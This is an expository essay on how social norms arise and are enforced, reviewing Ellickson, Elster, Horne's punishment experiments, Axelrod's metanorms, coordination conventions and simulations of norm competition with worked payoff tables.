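Piskorski and Gorbatâi used a larger body of data, Wikipedia's public record of what its editors do, to test Coleman's idea that close networks reward people who punish violators. The record shows when an editor undoes a colleague's work, when another editor reverses the undoing, and when others praise whoever stepped in, so the researchers could follow violations, punishments and rewards for punishers over time. Their results were broadly consistent with Coleman's mechanism.

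The test depends on network density, which researchers usually measure as the share of possible ties that exist. If an editor has four contacts, there are six possible ties among them, and if three of these exist, the density is one half. In a denser network, more of the people who see an editor punish someone can thank her.

However, the researchers could not assign density at random. Editors who work closely together may agree about what counts as a violation, and might punish more for that reason even if nobody thanked them. The study also concerns the enforcement of norms that Wikipedia already had. A close circle of editors could use the same rewards to defend a bad article against outsiders trying to correct it, so evidence that the mechanism works is not evidence that the norms it upholds are good.

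Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011) compared 33 nations in *Differences between tight and loose cultures*. They call a culture tight if it has many strong norms and tolerates little deviance, and loose if its norms are weak and it tolerates deviance. *Study rates 'tight', 'loose' scenarios in 33 countries* (Catt, 2011) reports that, in part of the survey, the researchers asked 6,823 people how appropriate it was to do each of twelve things, such as singing, arguing, flirting or eating, in each of fifteen settings, such as a library, a bus, a funeral or a job interview. If people think few of these acts are acceptable in most settings, they have little choice about how to behave in everyday life.

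Nations that had faced more ecological and historical threats, such as scarce resources or high population density, tended to be tighter. An instrumental theorist would expect this, because people who are short of food or crowded together can do one another more harm and so have more to gain from firm rules.

The correlation could also arise if the influence ran the other way, at least for some of the threats. Strict norms might help large populations live close together, so tightness could cause density. Religion or a long history of strong government could affect both. Neighbouring countries share much of their history, so 33 nations provide fewer than 33 independent pieces of evidence. Following nations before and after a new threat would be a better test, because it would show whether the threat or the strict norms came first.

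Even if threats do make cultures tighter, people may not get the particular norms they need. A country facing famine could use a norm against hoarding grain, but it is hard to see how disapproving of people who sing on buses would help. Perhaps people who are used to strict rules in small matters find it easier to keep the important ones, but the survey did not test that. A correlation between threat and strictness also doesn't show that the strict nations fared better than they would have with looser norms, because they may have become stricter than the threats warranted.

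### Elster's objections

In a 1989 article, Elster attacks the theory more directly by denying that norms generally make everyone better off. One of his examples is the norm against offering to buy someone's place in a bus queue. The person asked can refuse, and nobody else in the queue loses a place if the sale goes ahead. Some people would gain if such offers were acceptable, yet most of us would be embarrassed to make one.

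A defender could reply that the norm has a hidden benefit. If places were for sale, people with no wish to travel might join the queue to sell theirs, making it longer. This is quite plausible, but an ingenious person can find a hidden benefit in almost any norm, and Ellickson himself warns that explanations after the fact risk being too pat. The reply has some force only if queues do grow longer where people sell their positions.

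Elster also points out that many norms that would benefit everyone do not exist. Ellickson's whalers, for example, had no norm limiting the catch, though they were running out of whales. Such gaps refute the functionalist idea that a group's need is enough to produce a norm, but they do not contradict the modest claim about existing norms.

His most important objection is that a norm's benefits explain the norm only if they somehow lead people to follow it, teach it or punish those who break it.

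Ellickson can largely meet this objection for Shasta County. A rancher whose neighbour controls his cattle has a reason to help that neighbour with his fences, and a victim of stray cattle has a reason to complain about their owner. The benefits of the norm therefore give people reasons to uphold it. These reasons explain the norm's persistence better than its origin. Nothing comparable connects the threats a nation faces with its rules about singing on the bus.

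### Why useful norms may be scarce

Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, explain why many useful norms might be missing. (This is the judge Richard Posner. His son Eric's criticism of close-knit groups comes below.) Norms and laws are both public goods, but politicians can claim credit only for laws, and the state can pay to enforce those out of taxes. People who enforce a norm have to bear the burden themselves. We should therefore expect people to create too few norms and enforce them too little.

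Posner and Rasmusen qualify this conclusion. Some norms are bad, so it is good that they are hard to create and enforce. Norms are also hard to get rid of, so a society can have many of them even if it produces new ones slowly.

The shortage should be worst where people lose a lot by punishing others. But Posner and Rasmusen note that people can gain by avoiding someone. If a man's behaviour shows that he is unreliable, refusing to deal with him protects other people and also punishes him. This may partly explain why gossip worked so well in Shasta County. People who spread it lost little, and people who heard it learned whom to trust.

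Parents may also have private reasons to teach a norm that benefits others. Posner and Rasmusen give the example of a daughter who will one day look for a job. The job pays her 40, her work is worth 50 to the employer, and she could steal 30 without getting caught. The employer therefore gains 10 if she is honest and loses 20 if she steals.

| | Employer hires her | Employer does not hire her |
|---|---|---|
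| **Daughter who would feel no guilt** | She steals: 70 for her, −20 for him | 0, 0 |
| **Daughter whose guilt would outweigh 30** | She is honest: 40 for her, 10 for him | 0, 0 |

If an employer can tell, perhaps from her references, whether an applicant would feel guilty about stealing, he hires only applicants who would. Parents who want their daughter to do well therefore teach her to feel that guilt. She gets the job, and she never feels the guilt because she does not steal.

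This is the kind of mechanism Elster asks for, because the daughter benefits from being honest, which gives her parents a reason to teach her honesty. But it works only for harms to people who can choose whether to deal with her. An employer can refuse to hire a thief, but someone who lives downwind of a smoky chimney did not choose its owner. Posner and Rasmusen add that parents who think only of their child's interests might do better to teach shame than guilt, since a child who fears only exposure can still break norms in secret.

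### Can close-knit groups have inefficient norms?

Ellickson's hypothesis avoids much of this problem because it concerns groups whose members can easily punish one another. The legal scholar Eric Posner (1996), in *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms*, argues that even these groups are likely to have inefficient norms under a variety of plausible conditions, meaning norms that keep members from gaining all they could by acting together. He attributes this to members' differing information, strategic behavior, and inherited moral traditions.

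Ellickson's interviews suggest how each of these could cause trouble. When Tom Hailey found Curtis McCall's cattle on his land, McCall acted as if they had got in by accident. Hailey later found a block of salt there that someone had evidently left for the cattle. A norm that forgives accidents gives people a reason to pretend that deliberate harm was accidental, and the victim often can't tell.

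Brennan refused the hay because he preferred to keep Ellis in his debt. That may have been shrewd, but it also meant that Ellis did not have to pay for the damage.

By tradition, residents thought it cold to settle a trespass with money. If your goat ate your neighbour's tomatoes, you were supposed to help replant them. That custom is pleasant when you both have time to garden, but if you are busy and your neighbour would prefer cash, payment could leave you both better off. Many decades earlier, a cattleman had agreed to pay for trespass damage in a closed-range area just south of the county, where the law required payment, and other cattlemen rebuked him for setting a bad precedent.

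These examples show that even a close-knit group can have norms that prevent some useful deals. The county's norms may still have been efficient overall, because refusing money might help to preserve friendships that are worth more than the occasional lost bargain.

Eric Posner also distinguishes three tests of whether a rule is efficient. The first is whether rational people chose it in conditions where their choices would increase social wealth. The second is whether it would survive competition with other rules in a process that favours efficient ones. The third is only whether it fits an economic model of efficient behaviour. Ellickson relies mainly on the third, which is the easiest to pass because the analyst can build the model after learning what the rule is.

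In Ellickson's defence, he claims only a tendency, and only for everyday problems. Many of the most notorious norms arguably deal with other kinds of problem. But his supporters shouldn't redefine "everyday" to exclude each new counterexample. Corsican villagers knew one another well and, as Posner and Rasmusen mention, ostracised men who refused to avenge an injury. Anyone who says that vengeance isn't an everyday problem, even where feuds are common, needs a reason other than that counting it would make the hypothesis false.

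The evidence best supports the narrow claim that where people deal with one another constantly, suffer similar small harms and can easily punish offenders, they often have norms that leave them better off than they would be without any. Shasta County is a good example, but it does not show that such norms are the best these groups could have, and it gives little reason to expect useful norms among strangers.

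Ellickson suggests a way to test more than this. He says that an analyst who cannot predict exactly which rule a group will adopt can still name many that it will not. For Shasta County, an analyst could have predicted that no norm would let people keep whatever stray cattle they find. That would have been correct, but a theory that ranchers simply follow their parents' idea of property would predict the same thing. A more useful test would need a rule that is traditional but that the hypothesis rules out.

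## Why do people enforce norms, and does enforcement follow harm?

Shasta County's ranchers gossiped about people who let their cattle stray, and stray cattle did damage. If the ranchers had gossiped as much about people who painted their barns an unusual colour, their close ties could have helped them enforce a useless norm equally well. So whether close-knit groups develop useful norms depends partly on whether people punish harmful acts more readily than harmless ones.

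Christine Horne points out in *The Rewards of Punishment* (2009) that people often let harmful behaviour pass, and that some norms govern things as trivial as the colour of a man's belt and shoes. These observations count against what she calls the consequentialist approach, which assumes that people punish only to stop harm and so predicts that they will punish more damaging acts more heavily.

### Rewards for punishing

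Horne's own theory is relational and starts from dependence, which is how much a person values a relationship and what he can get from it. People who depend on one another have an extra reason to prevent harm, because they lose something when their friends do. For example, a farmer may be unable to borrow from a neighbour who has been robbed.

People also care how others will judge them for punishing or failing to punish. In WSU News' *Confronting bad behavior*, Horne says, "We punish because we care what people think of us." Someone who confronts a violator shows that she knows the group's rules and will go to some trouble for them, which makes her look like a good person to deal with.

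In Horne's view, other members reward the punisher to keep her friendship. If they don't support her after an unpleasant confrontation, she may turn to someone more loyal. The more they depend on her, the more they have to lose. They would have this reason to reward her even if the punishment did no good.

In the group of ten, one member could gain 3 by an act that made each of the others lose 1, and the punisher lost 2 by stopping him. Suppose the others' approval is worth 2 to the punisher. We can then compare this act with a milder one that makes each of the others lose only 0.2.

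| | Act costs each other person 1 | Act costs each other person 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher, without approval** | −1 | −1.8 |
| **Punisher, with approval worth 2** | +1 | +0.2 |
| **Each member, if all ten do the act once** | −6 | +1.2 |
| **Each member, if nobody does it** | 0 | 0 |

When punishers receive approval, they gain by punishing in both cases. If the act harms every other person by 1, the resulting norm is useful. If it harms them by only 0.2, each member gives up 3 to avoid losing 1.8, so the norm leaves everyone 1.2 worse off than having no norm and is not Pareto-efficient.

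The other eight gain only 1.6 between them when someone stops this mild nuisance, but they might still give approval worth 2 to the punisher. They would lose by doing so if giving approval were as great a burden to them as it was a benefit to the punisher. But approval often takes little effort to give, and on Horne's theory people give it partly to keep the punisher's friendship.

### Horne's experiments

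In *Norm Enforcement in Heterogeneous Groups* (2008), Horne varied harm and dependence separately in a four-player game. In each round, players could contribute to a group fund at their own expense. A contribution gave every member 2 points in some groups and 6 in others, so failing to contribute did more harm in the 6-point groups. Players then decided how many of their points to keep and how many to give to each of the others.

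In low-dependence groups, a point from someone else was worth the same as one of your own. In high-dependence groups it was worth three times as much, so two players who gave each other ten points both came out 20 ahead. Horne measured punishment by how much less people gave to those who had not contributed than to those who had. The punisher didn't directly lose any points by withholding them, though the other player might give her less in return.

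The size of the harm made no difference by itself. Punishment was strongest where contributions were worth 6 and players also depended heavily on one another. In groups where players had conflicting interests in the fund, those who depended on the others tended to enforce the norm the others preferred, though they did not necessarily follow it themselves.

To test whether people reward punishers, Horne used a different game, in which a computer-simulated thief stole from group members. Each victim could punish the thief, at a cost, or do nothing. The other members could then respond to the decision by giving the victim more or fewer points. In four experiments, dependence among members strengthened the metanorm in favour of punishing, as members who depended more on one another gave larger rewards to victims who punished. The metanorm in turn strengthened enforcement, as victims punished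 more often where the rewards were larger.

Horne and Cutlip (2002) predicted that a higher cost of punishing would make people less willing to punish but lead others to give larger rewards to those who did, and their results mostly supported the predictions. In *Explaining Norm Enforcement* (2007), Horne found that concern for relationships explained the rewards, while the costs and benefits of the punishment did not. Players who depended heavily on one another rewarded punishment even when it cost the group more than it saved, and the rewards encouraged more punishment.

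Other evidence suggests that punishers often get no such reward. Eriksson, Andersson and Strimling (2017), in *When is it appropriate to reprimand a norm violation?*, report that experiments with economic games typically fail to find that punishing selfish behaviour improves the punisher's reputation. Horne's results may differ because her players wanted something from one another afterwards, whereas players in many other games do not. That would fit her theory, but the theory would then do little to explain why anyone confronts a stranger.

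### Guessing what others want punished

People usually have to decide whether to punish before they know how others will react. Horne tested whether they take unusual behaviour as a clue to that reaction. Each participant and seven simulated players chose between the letters X and W, and the participant saw six of the others' choices before choosing. Everyone then gave points to the others, and the participant went first.

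When the letters meant nothing, participants did not punish people for making the less common choice. In another experiment, Horne told participants that research had linked a preference for one of the two patterns with having more friends. They gave fewer points to players who made the less common choice, even though it hurt nobody.

Enforcement only partly follows harm. In *Metanorm expectations*, Horne, Chen and colleagues (2009) found that people punished unusual behaviour if it detracted from the group's welfare, but that how socially desirable the behaviour seemed also mattered. Irwin and Horne found in *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment* that people may even punish unusual generosity.

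Expectations can also stop people from acting against serious harm. Horne showed students pictures of a "good" or a "bad" neighbourhood and asked them to imagine seeing a crime there. Students who saw the bad neighbourhood said they would be less likely to try to stop the crime, and their expectations of what the residents would think of them for stepping in completely explained the difference. The students only said what they would do about an imaginary crime, which is much easier than doing it, but researchers have long found less informal control in poor and unstable neighbourhoods. Horne's result suggests this could happen even if the residents care about crime as much as people elsewhere do.

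### Where does the chain of sanctions end?

If people punish because others reward or threaten them, the others' motives need explaining too. Elster objected in 1989 that the chain of sanctions must end somewhere. A woman might scold a litterer because her friends would think less of her if she kept quiet. But hardly anyone would think less of her friends for not minding her silence. Elster concluded that people must impose some sanctions for reasons other than fear of being sanctioned themselves.

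In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the effect of also punishing people who fail to punish. In his computer simulation, a player who defects gains 3 and makes each of the other players lose 1. Anyone who sees the defection can punish it, which takes 2 from the punisher and 9 from the defector. Each of the 20 players has a level of boldness, which is how great a risk of being seen he will accept, and a level of vengefulness, which is the chance that he punishes a defection he sees. Players who score well leave more offspring, with occasional mutations.

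In this basic game, vengeful players lose points by punishing, so vengefulness tends to fall. Once it is low enough, players gain by being bold, and the norm against defecting sometimes collapsed in Axelrod's runs. He then added a metanorm, which let players also punish anyone they saw ignoring a defection. Players could now lose points for ignoring defections, so vengefulness rose and the norm held in all five runs. This required enough vengefulness at the start, because otherwise nobody would enforce the metanorm either. Matthews (2015), in *Evolution of Norms*, rebuilt the model and found that complete collapse was rare even without the metanorm, but that adding it led to high vengefulness faster and more predictably.

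Axelrod avoided Elster's problem by assuming that a single trait, vengefulness, determines both how readily a player punishes defectors and how readily he punishes people who let defectors go unpunished. If these were separate traits, a player could punish defectors, and so avoid being punished himself, without the further loss from punishing people who don't. Such players would do better than the rest, and people would stop enforcing the metanorm. Axelrod thought the link between the two traits was important, but he did not run a version of the model without it.

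Horne's theory needs no such link. People reward a punisher because they want to keep her friendship, so nobody has to reward them for doing so.

Henrich and Boyd (2001) offer another explanation for why people punish norm violators. They accept that people who cooperate without punishing do better than people who do both. But when nearly everyone obeys a norm, there are few violators to punish, and even less need to punish people who fail to punish violators. The disadvantage of punishing therefore shrinks with each further level of punishment, until a weak tendency to copy the majority can outweigh it.

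All three answers would work as well for a useless norm as for a useful one.

### Cooperation, "or anything else"

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in a 1992 article, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, that punishment can sustain any behavior, not only cooperation. In their model, strategies that earn more become more common. People who follow what they call a moralistic strategy do what the norm requires and punish anyone who does not, including people who fail to punish others when they should. Since failing to punish is itself a violation, anyone who lets it pass can also be punished, and so on without end.

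Suppose all ten members of the group are moralistic, and each would take 0.5 from a violator. Anyone who broke the rule would gain 3 and lose 4.5, so nobody breaks it. Nobody has to punish either, so members lose almost nothing by being ready to do so. The rule would be just as stable if the act harmed nobody or even benefited everyone, because a violator's gain and loss don't depend on how the act affects others. The same punishment could make people do anything that lowered their own payoff by less than 4.5.

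The argument concerns whether a norm can last once almost everyone enforces it. It does not explain how the norm starts, when a single moralist among nine violators would have to punish them all himself. It also does not show that people are as willing to enforce bad norms as good ones.

Abbink, Gangadharan, Handfield and Thrasher (2017) tested that in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*. They had 232 students at Monash University in Melbourne play a game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each round, everyone received 30 units and could put up to 20 of them into a group account. Unlike in the usual version of this game, the group never gained when people contributed.

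In some groups, each unit in the account paid 0.25 to each of the four members, so the group got back exactly what it put in. In others, each unit paid only 0.2 to each member, so contributing a unit cost the contributor 0.8, gave the other three 0.6 between them, and left the group 0.2 worse off. Half of the participants could punish one another after seeing who had contributed what, paying 1 unit to take 3 from someone else.

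| Average contribution per round | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Group breaks even** | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| **Group loses 0.2 per unit** | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Of the 116 participants who could punish, 83 did so at least once. Mostly, people who contributed a lot punished people who contributed little. Without punishment, contributions started high and then fell, while punishment kept them up.

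The damage was modest, though. Where contributing was wasteful, punishment raised contributions by 2.7 units a round. Over 20 rounds, this cost each player 10.8 of the 600 units they received, not counting what they spent on punishing and lost by being punished. The players also did not enforce anything close to full contribution, since the average contribution was 3.4 out of a maximum of 20.

To find out whether a norm explained this, the researchers showed 115 people the instructions for the wasteful game and asked how appropriate each possible contribution would be. Participants could earn an extra $10 by giving the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what others thought instead of their own opinion. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Some participants also saw the record of a real group's first 19 rounds. Among those who saw a game with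 punishment, the more punishment they saw, the more strongly they tended to condemn contributing nothing.

The researchers could not rule out that some players acted on personal moral convictions and would have contributed regardless of what others thought. They suggest the norm was one of fairness or generosity. People probably brought it from everyday life, where sharing usually does more good than it did in this game. Even in the game, a contribution helped the other three players, so someone who kept everything could look like a freeloader. The experiment shows that people will keep enforcing a familiar norm where it has become wasteful, but it does not show that they would enforce just any rule.

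The rewards Horne describes cannot explain the punishment in this experiment. Players never learned who had punished them, and players' labels changed every round, so punishers could not earn anyone's gratitude. When asked why they had punished, players mostly mentioned fairness or getting others to contribute more. This supports Elster's view that people impose some sanctions without expecting to be rewarded for it or penalised for holding back.

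### How enforcement weakens

If enforcement depends on relationships, a norm can weaken while the behaviour it forbids stays just as harmful. Horne tested this with groups that had a tax-funded legal system. Higher taxes made the system stronger, which made it cheaper for a member to have a violator punished. As members used the system more, they supported one another less and came to value their relationships less. Where the system was weak, members did more of the punishing themselves and received more rewards for it.

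Enforcing norms can therefore strengthen the ties that make people enforce them. Horne expects that, if nothing interrupts this process, a group will become more and more controlling until its members enforce norms that bring them little benefit. Anything that makes people need one another less, such as employment law or the internet, could interrupt it.

In *Norms: An Integrated Framework* (2020), Horne and the sociologist Stefanie Mollborn combine three approaches to norms, partly to understand how norms change and erode. Under the consequentialist approach, a norm should weaken when the behaviour it forbids stops doing harm, or when people stop believing that it does. Under the relational approach, it should weaken when people depend less on one another or no longer expect support for enforcing it. Under the agentic approach, people interpret norms, argue about them and use them for their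 own purposes, so a norm could erode as people accept more excuses for breaking it, even if nobody rejects the rule itself.

A village might forbid washing clothes in the stream because people drink from it. Once the village gets piped water, washing there no longer harms anyone, and a consequentialist would expect the rule to fade. A relational theorist would expect the villagers to keep scolding offenders as long as they still needed one another's help at harvest. If they also bought harvesting machines and stopped needing that help, the rule could fade for either reason, so its fading would not show which theory was right.

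## When several rules are possible, what decides which becomes the norm?

A village that gets its drinking water from a stream could keep that water clean in several ways. It could forbid washing in the stream, allow washing only downstream of the last house, or have everyone fetch water before the washing starts. Any of these rules might work if most people followed it. The need for clean water explains why the villagers want a rule, but not which one they end up with.

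### Salience and precedent

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth is no better a meeting place than many others, but it stands out, and each person could guess that it would stand out to the other. But what stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central.

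The philosopher David Lewis applied this idea to problems that recur. His example in *Convention* (1969) was Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to ring back while the other waited, since if both rang, both found the line busy. The residents' convention was that the original caller rang back. The opposite rule would have worked too, but once people had done it one way, the precedent stood out, and each success strengthened it. *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, by Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, starts from Lewis's view that conventions are stable but partly arbitrary solutions to repeated coordination problems.

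Precedent guides only people who know of it. In Mohan and Biro's (2026) *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, pairs of people playing a colour-matching game developed arbitrary rankings of the colours, which determined what they chose whenever two colours appeared together. When an experienced player played with a newcomer, the pair formed a convention faster, but it did not reproduce the experienced player's old ranking. Experience seems to have taught these players how to reach a convention but not enabled them to impose their own. A newcomer has far more influence in a pair than in a village of two hundred, so precedents should survive better in the village.

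An early accident can also affect later rules. *The emergence of consensus* describes an experiment by Bruno Galantucci in which pairs of people had to meet in a set of rooms on a screen. They could communicate only through a sliding trackpad that made writing impossible. Some pairs based their signs on movement and others on position, but each pair's new signs were related to its earlier ones.

People can also manage without a fixed rule. Drivers keep to one side of the road, while pedestrians mostly work out on the spot how to pass each other. Hawkins and his co-authors describe a laboratory game in which two players move towards two rewards, one larger than the other, and get nothing if both go for the same one. When the rewards were 1 and 2 cents and the players could watch each other move, they mostly adjusted to each other as they moved. When the larger reward was 4 cents, players who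 could watch each other formed more stable norms than players who had to choose blindly.

Some pairs took turns getting the larger reward, as Thibaut and Kelley expected of people who repeatedly want different things. Taking turns can appeal to people without any precedent, so the payoffs can make some rules more likely than others even in a coordination problem.

### Common acts and harmful acts

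People may come to demand whatever most of them already do. Christine Horne compared this behaviour-based explanation with the externality-based one that instrumental theorists give, in her chapter of the 2001 volume *Social Norms*. As Hechter and Opp summarise the behaviour-based explanation, existing patterns of behaviour become norms partly because people value consistency and want others to be predictable.

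The two explanations disagree most clearly about acts that are both common and harmful. If nearly every household empties its waste into the stream, the behaviour-based explanation predicts that people will come to accept this as proper, while the externality-based explanation predicts a norm against it.

Another chapter in the volume, by Satoshi Kanazawa and Mary Still, gives a behaviour-based account. They argue that women tend to choose monogamous marriage where men's resources are fairly equal, and polygynous marriage where a few men are much richer than the rest. They found that the marriage norms of different countries reflect these choices. They limit the argument to norms that prescribe what people are likely to do anyway. Even so, the influence could run the other way, because few women will choose polygyny in a country that already condemns it.

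Horne applied both explanations to norms about women's sexual behaviour in parts of Africa. These norms differ greatly from place to place, and she concluded that externalities explained the differences best. She then derived conflicting predictions from the two explanations about norms for who should control other people's behaviour, and tested them in an experiment, where a researcher can vary how common an act is separately from how much harm it does. Horne later found that people did not punish an uncommon choice between meaningless letters, which counts against the idea that a behaviour becomes a norm just by being common.

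Other research on African marriage also suggests that the content of norms follows interests. In *The Shadow of Indebtedness*, Horne, Dodoo and Dodoo studied bridewealth, the payment that a groom's family makes to the bride's. They argued that the payment strengthens norms that limit a wife's say over childbearing, and found support for this in how rural women in Ghana's Volta Region responded to invented cases. The payment plausibly gives the husband's relatives a stake in her decision, since they may feel they have lost something they paid for if she wants no more children. In *Do Bridewealth Payments Reduce Female Reproductive Autonomy?*, Dodoo, Horne and Dodoo extended the method to men and defined norms by how people expected the community to react to a wife.

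In *On the Economic Origins of Constraints on Women's Sexuality*, Becker (2018) used data on 500,000 women in 34 countries and found tighter constraints on women from societies that had historically depended more on herding. Herding often kept men away for long periods, so they were less certain that their wives' children were theirs and had more to gain from controlling their wives. Becker compared women within the same country, so differences between national governments cannot account for the result.

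However, an anxious husband could want any of several restrictions. Becker studied an especially invasive form of genital cutting, limits on women's movement, and norms about sexual behaviour. Men's absence can explain why a society controls women strictly, but not why one society cuts girls while another keeps them indoors.

Sometimes a second interest narrows the choice. In the same volume as Horne's chapter, Gary Alan Fine describes the members of a Minnesota mushroom society, who compete because a mushroom one member picks is lost to the others. "First come, first served" would have settled who owned each mushroom, but it would have caused bad feeling. The members wanted to stay on good terms, so they developed a norm of restraint in collecting instead.

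### A shared name that nobody planned

The telephone users of Oberlin could learn from each call whether their rule worked. But in a large population, most people never meet, and no one sees what everyone else does. Some theories therefore hold that agreement needs leadership, a reward for general agreement, or information about the whole group. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) tested whether a population could reach agreement without any of them.

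The players were recruited on the web, and everyone in a group saw a picture of the same face. In each round, a player and a partner typed a name for the face at the same time. Each earned $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. The two then saw each other's choice and moved on to new partners. Players did not know how many people were in the group, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

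The researchers varied who could meet whom:

- In spatial networks, each player met only the four players nearest to them.
- In random networks, each player also had four possible partners, but the researchers assigned them at random.
- In fully mixed groups, anyone could meet anyone else.

In groups of 24, players in spatial networks quickly agreed with their neighbours. In some groups, half of all attempts to agree succeeded as early as the fourth round. But after 25 rounds, the average success rate in both spatial and random networks was still no higher than 75%, and only a third of the players on average used the most popular name. Fully mixed groups started more slowly, but by round 12 one name had spread to more than 60% of the players, and it reached everyone between rounds 20 and 22.

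The early agreement in the spatial and random networks hindered wider agreement. In 25 rounds, a player with four possible partners meets each of them about six times. If a few neighbours settle on "Mary" and another cluster settles on "Lisa", a player between the clusters will match some partners and miss others whichever name she uses, so neither name spreads much. In a fully mixed group of 24, she meets each of the others only about once. Agreeing with one partner is little help with the next, so she does best to use the name she has heard most often. Any name that becomes slightly more common than the others therefore tends to spread further.

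The pattern was the same in groups of 48. In a fully mixed group of 96, each player could meet fewer than a third of the others in 30 rounds, yet the group agreed about as quickly as the groups of 24. In a survey afterwards, every respondent from a fully mixed group could report the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it.

A group evidently does not need an obvious favourite in order to agree on a name. Centola and Baronchelli tested this by having some players choose from ten names, listed in a different random order for each player. The results were the same as in the other trials, where players proposed more names than there were people in the group. Still, the winning name may not have been decided purely by chance, because a name that slightly more people thought of at the start would have had an advantage.

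The games lasted only about 30 rounds, and the players in the spatial and random networks might have agreed if they had played longer. Still, the result resembles regional differences in American speech. Hawkins and his co-authors point out that the pronunciation of "pecan" and the word for a fizzy drink ("soda", "pop" or "coke") vary by region, as we would expect if people talk mostly to others nearby.

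The experiment was about conventions, since players had no reason to blame anyone for choosing a different name, though some conventions later acquire moral force. Every name paid equally well, so the experiment did not test whether groups choose better rules over worse ones. Researchers have since had groups of language models play similar naming games.

### When people want different rules

Nobody in the naming game cared which name won. Many norms are harder to agree on because people do care. Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, built a computer model of this situation. Karl-Dieter Opp was one of the four authors. The model works as follows:

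1. Simulated people fill a grid. Each permanently prefers behaviour 1 or behaviour 2, but may start out doing either.
2. The computer picks a person and a partner within a certain distance. Each gets a payoff of A if they behave alike, and a payoff of B for doing what they prefer.
3. Each of the two then looks at someone nearby who shares their preference. If that person earned more in their last meeting, they may copy that person's behaviour, and the bigger the difference, the more likely they are to do so.
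4. Occasionally, people switch behaviour at random.

In the main simulations, A was 1 and B was 0.5. A person who prefers behaviour 1 then has these payoffs.

| | Partner does 1 | Partner does 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Does 1** | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Does 2** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a share *s* of the people he meets do what he prefers. He can expect B + *s*A if he does it too, and (1 − *s*)A if he does the opposite. He gains by giving up his preference if *s* is less than (1 − B/A)/2, which is a quarter with these payoffs. If B is larger than A, he never gains by giving it up, so the two behaviours coexist.

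When people could meet others over a large distance, the outcome depended on how many people preferred each behaviour and what they did at the start. The fourth column below follows from the first three.

| Share who prefer 1 | Of these, share who start with 1 | Of the rest, share who start with 2 | Share of everyone who start with 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Both behaviours coexist |
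| 50% | 90% | 40% | 75% | Nearly everyone does 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Nearly everyone does 1 |
| 80% | 25% | 90% | 22% | Nearly everyone does 2 |

The quarter threshold explains much of this. In the third row, people on both sides first drift towards what they prefer. But only 20% prefer behaviour 2, which is less than a quarter, so this minority soon does better by conforming. With a 60% majority, the 40% minority would be large enough to hold out. Helbing and his co-authors found that a 60% majority's preferred behaviour did not become the norm.

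In the last row, a 20% minority sets the norm. The paper's explanation is the minority's stronger initial commitment, meaning the share of its members who start out doing what they prefer. But only 22% of the whole population starts with behaviour 1, so behaviour 2, which the minority prefers, is already far more common. Even full commitment by the minority would not be enough, since by the same arithmetic behaviour 2 would become the norm only if more than two thirds of the majority also started with it. The model shows how a minority's norm can survive once most people follow it, but not how the minority got them to follow it.

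The average payoff is 1.1 when everyone follows the minority's norm and 1.4 when everyone follows the majority's. Switching to the majority's norm would raise the total but would not be a Pareto improvement, because each member of the minority would lose 0.5.

When people could meet only their closest neighbours, the grid split into patches with different norms and sharp borders, much like the clusters in the spatial naming game. The borders kept moving, and after a very long time one norm might cover the whole grid.

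### Pressing others to conform

Helbing and colleagues then raised B to 1.2, so that people would do as they liked unless others punished them. They compared two kinds of punishment. Under behaviour-based punishment, people punish anyone who acts differently from themselves. Under preference-based punishment, people punish anyone who does what they privately dislike, even if they are doing it themselves. In both cases, the punisher loses something and the person punished usually loses more.

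Behaviour-based punishment was much better at producing a shared norm. Preference-based punishment worked only slowly with an 80% majority and could fail completely with a 60% majority.

The reason is that giving in can change whom a person punishes. Suppose a woman in the minority switches to behaviour 1, the majority's behaviour, to avoid punishment. If she punishes according to her behaviour, she now punishes people who do behaviour 2, which adds to the pressure that made her switch. If she punishes according to her preference, she still punishes people who do behaviour 1, so the pressure against it stays just as strong however many people have adopted it.

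Behaviour-based punishment increases the loss from every mismatch, as though matching had become more valuable. By the model's formula, a minority of 20% gives in once the punisher's loss and the punished person's loss add up to more than 1, and a minority of 40% gives in once they add up to more than 5. These results depend on the assumption that people punish automatically, without weighing up whether it is worthwhile, but in real life someone who has conformed reluctantly might well punish nobody.

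In a further version, people punished more severely when most of their neighbours behaved as they did. Preferences were evenly split, and at first everyone did what they preferred, which could continue for a long time. Then, by chance, one behaviour became common enough in a small area for its followers to punish the others heavily, and it spread from there until nearly everyone had adopted it. Each behaviour was equally likely to become the norm.

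In this simulation, small neighbourhoods made a shared norm possible, whereas in the naming game they prevented one. The naming game began in confusion, and local agreement blocked general agreement. This simulation began with two behaviours in balance, and only a neighbourhood where one behaviour happened to be much more common could upset that balance. Such chance imbalances are common in small groups and very rare in large ones. A coin tossed 12 times will fall the same way at least nine times in about one try out of seven, but a coin tossed 300 times will almost never fall the same way at least 225 times.

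### How predictable is the content of a norm?

If people's payoffs determined what they thought appropriate, we could predict the content of norms without knowing any history. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, propose that an outcome seems less appropriate the greater people's total dissatisfaction with it. Each person's dissatisfaction depends on how much better they could have done under other outcomes.

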